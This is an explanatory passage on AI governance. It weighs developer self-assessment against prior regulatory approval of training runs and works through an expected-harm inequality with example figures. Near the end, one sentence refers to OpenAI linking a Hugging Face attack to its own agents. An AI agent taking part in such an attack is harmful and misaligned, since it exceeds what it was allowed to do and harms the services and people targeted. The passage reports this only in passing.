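Supporters of self-assessment can point out that nobody could review every small training run, and that most runs would be harmless. Most of the violations found among Japanese exporters were unintentional. Clear rules, compute warnings and advance rulings could prevent many errors of this kind at much lower cost than licensing. Reviewers would then have time for the few runs that need close review.

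Supporters of prior approval reply that an audit comes too late if a single model can cause irreversible harm. A dangerous model is just as dangerous if its developer misclassified it by mistake. Prior approval would help honest developers most, because they would submit their plans and a reviewer could spot the error, whereas a developer that hides its chips would evade both prior approval and audits.

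A simple calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Let e be the share of runs that developers would wrongly include, s the share of those errors that a reviewer would catch, u the chance that self-reporting and audits would fail to stop such a run in time, D the average harm it would then do, and c the cost of reviewing and delaying one run. Prior approval is worth its cost when

e × s × u × D > c

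Suppose e is 5%, s is 80%, u is 50% and c is $300,000. Prior approval is then worthwhile if D is above $15 million. If the worst outcome would cost $1 trillion, a wrongly included run would need only a 1 in 67,000 chance of causing it for D to reach that threshold.

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP easily meets that condition for someone who thinks it could lead towards human extinction. Someone who regards such a run as ordinary commercial software would put the risk far lower and see licensing as a waste. Even MIRI's team accepts self-assessment below 10²² FLOP, so the two sides disagree mostly about how danger rises with compute, and auditing developers' paperwork cannot settle that question.

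They also differ over u, the chance of noticing an error too late, and this is easier to investigate. OpenAI needed about a week to link the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, while the example run would take less than two weeks. If cloud warnings and automatic compute totals could reliably stop an honest developer at its limit, u would be close to zero for compute errors, and prior approval would add little. Errors about purpose or capability would not trigger an automatic warning, so u would remain high for them.
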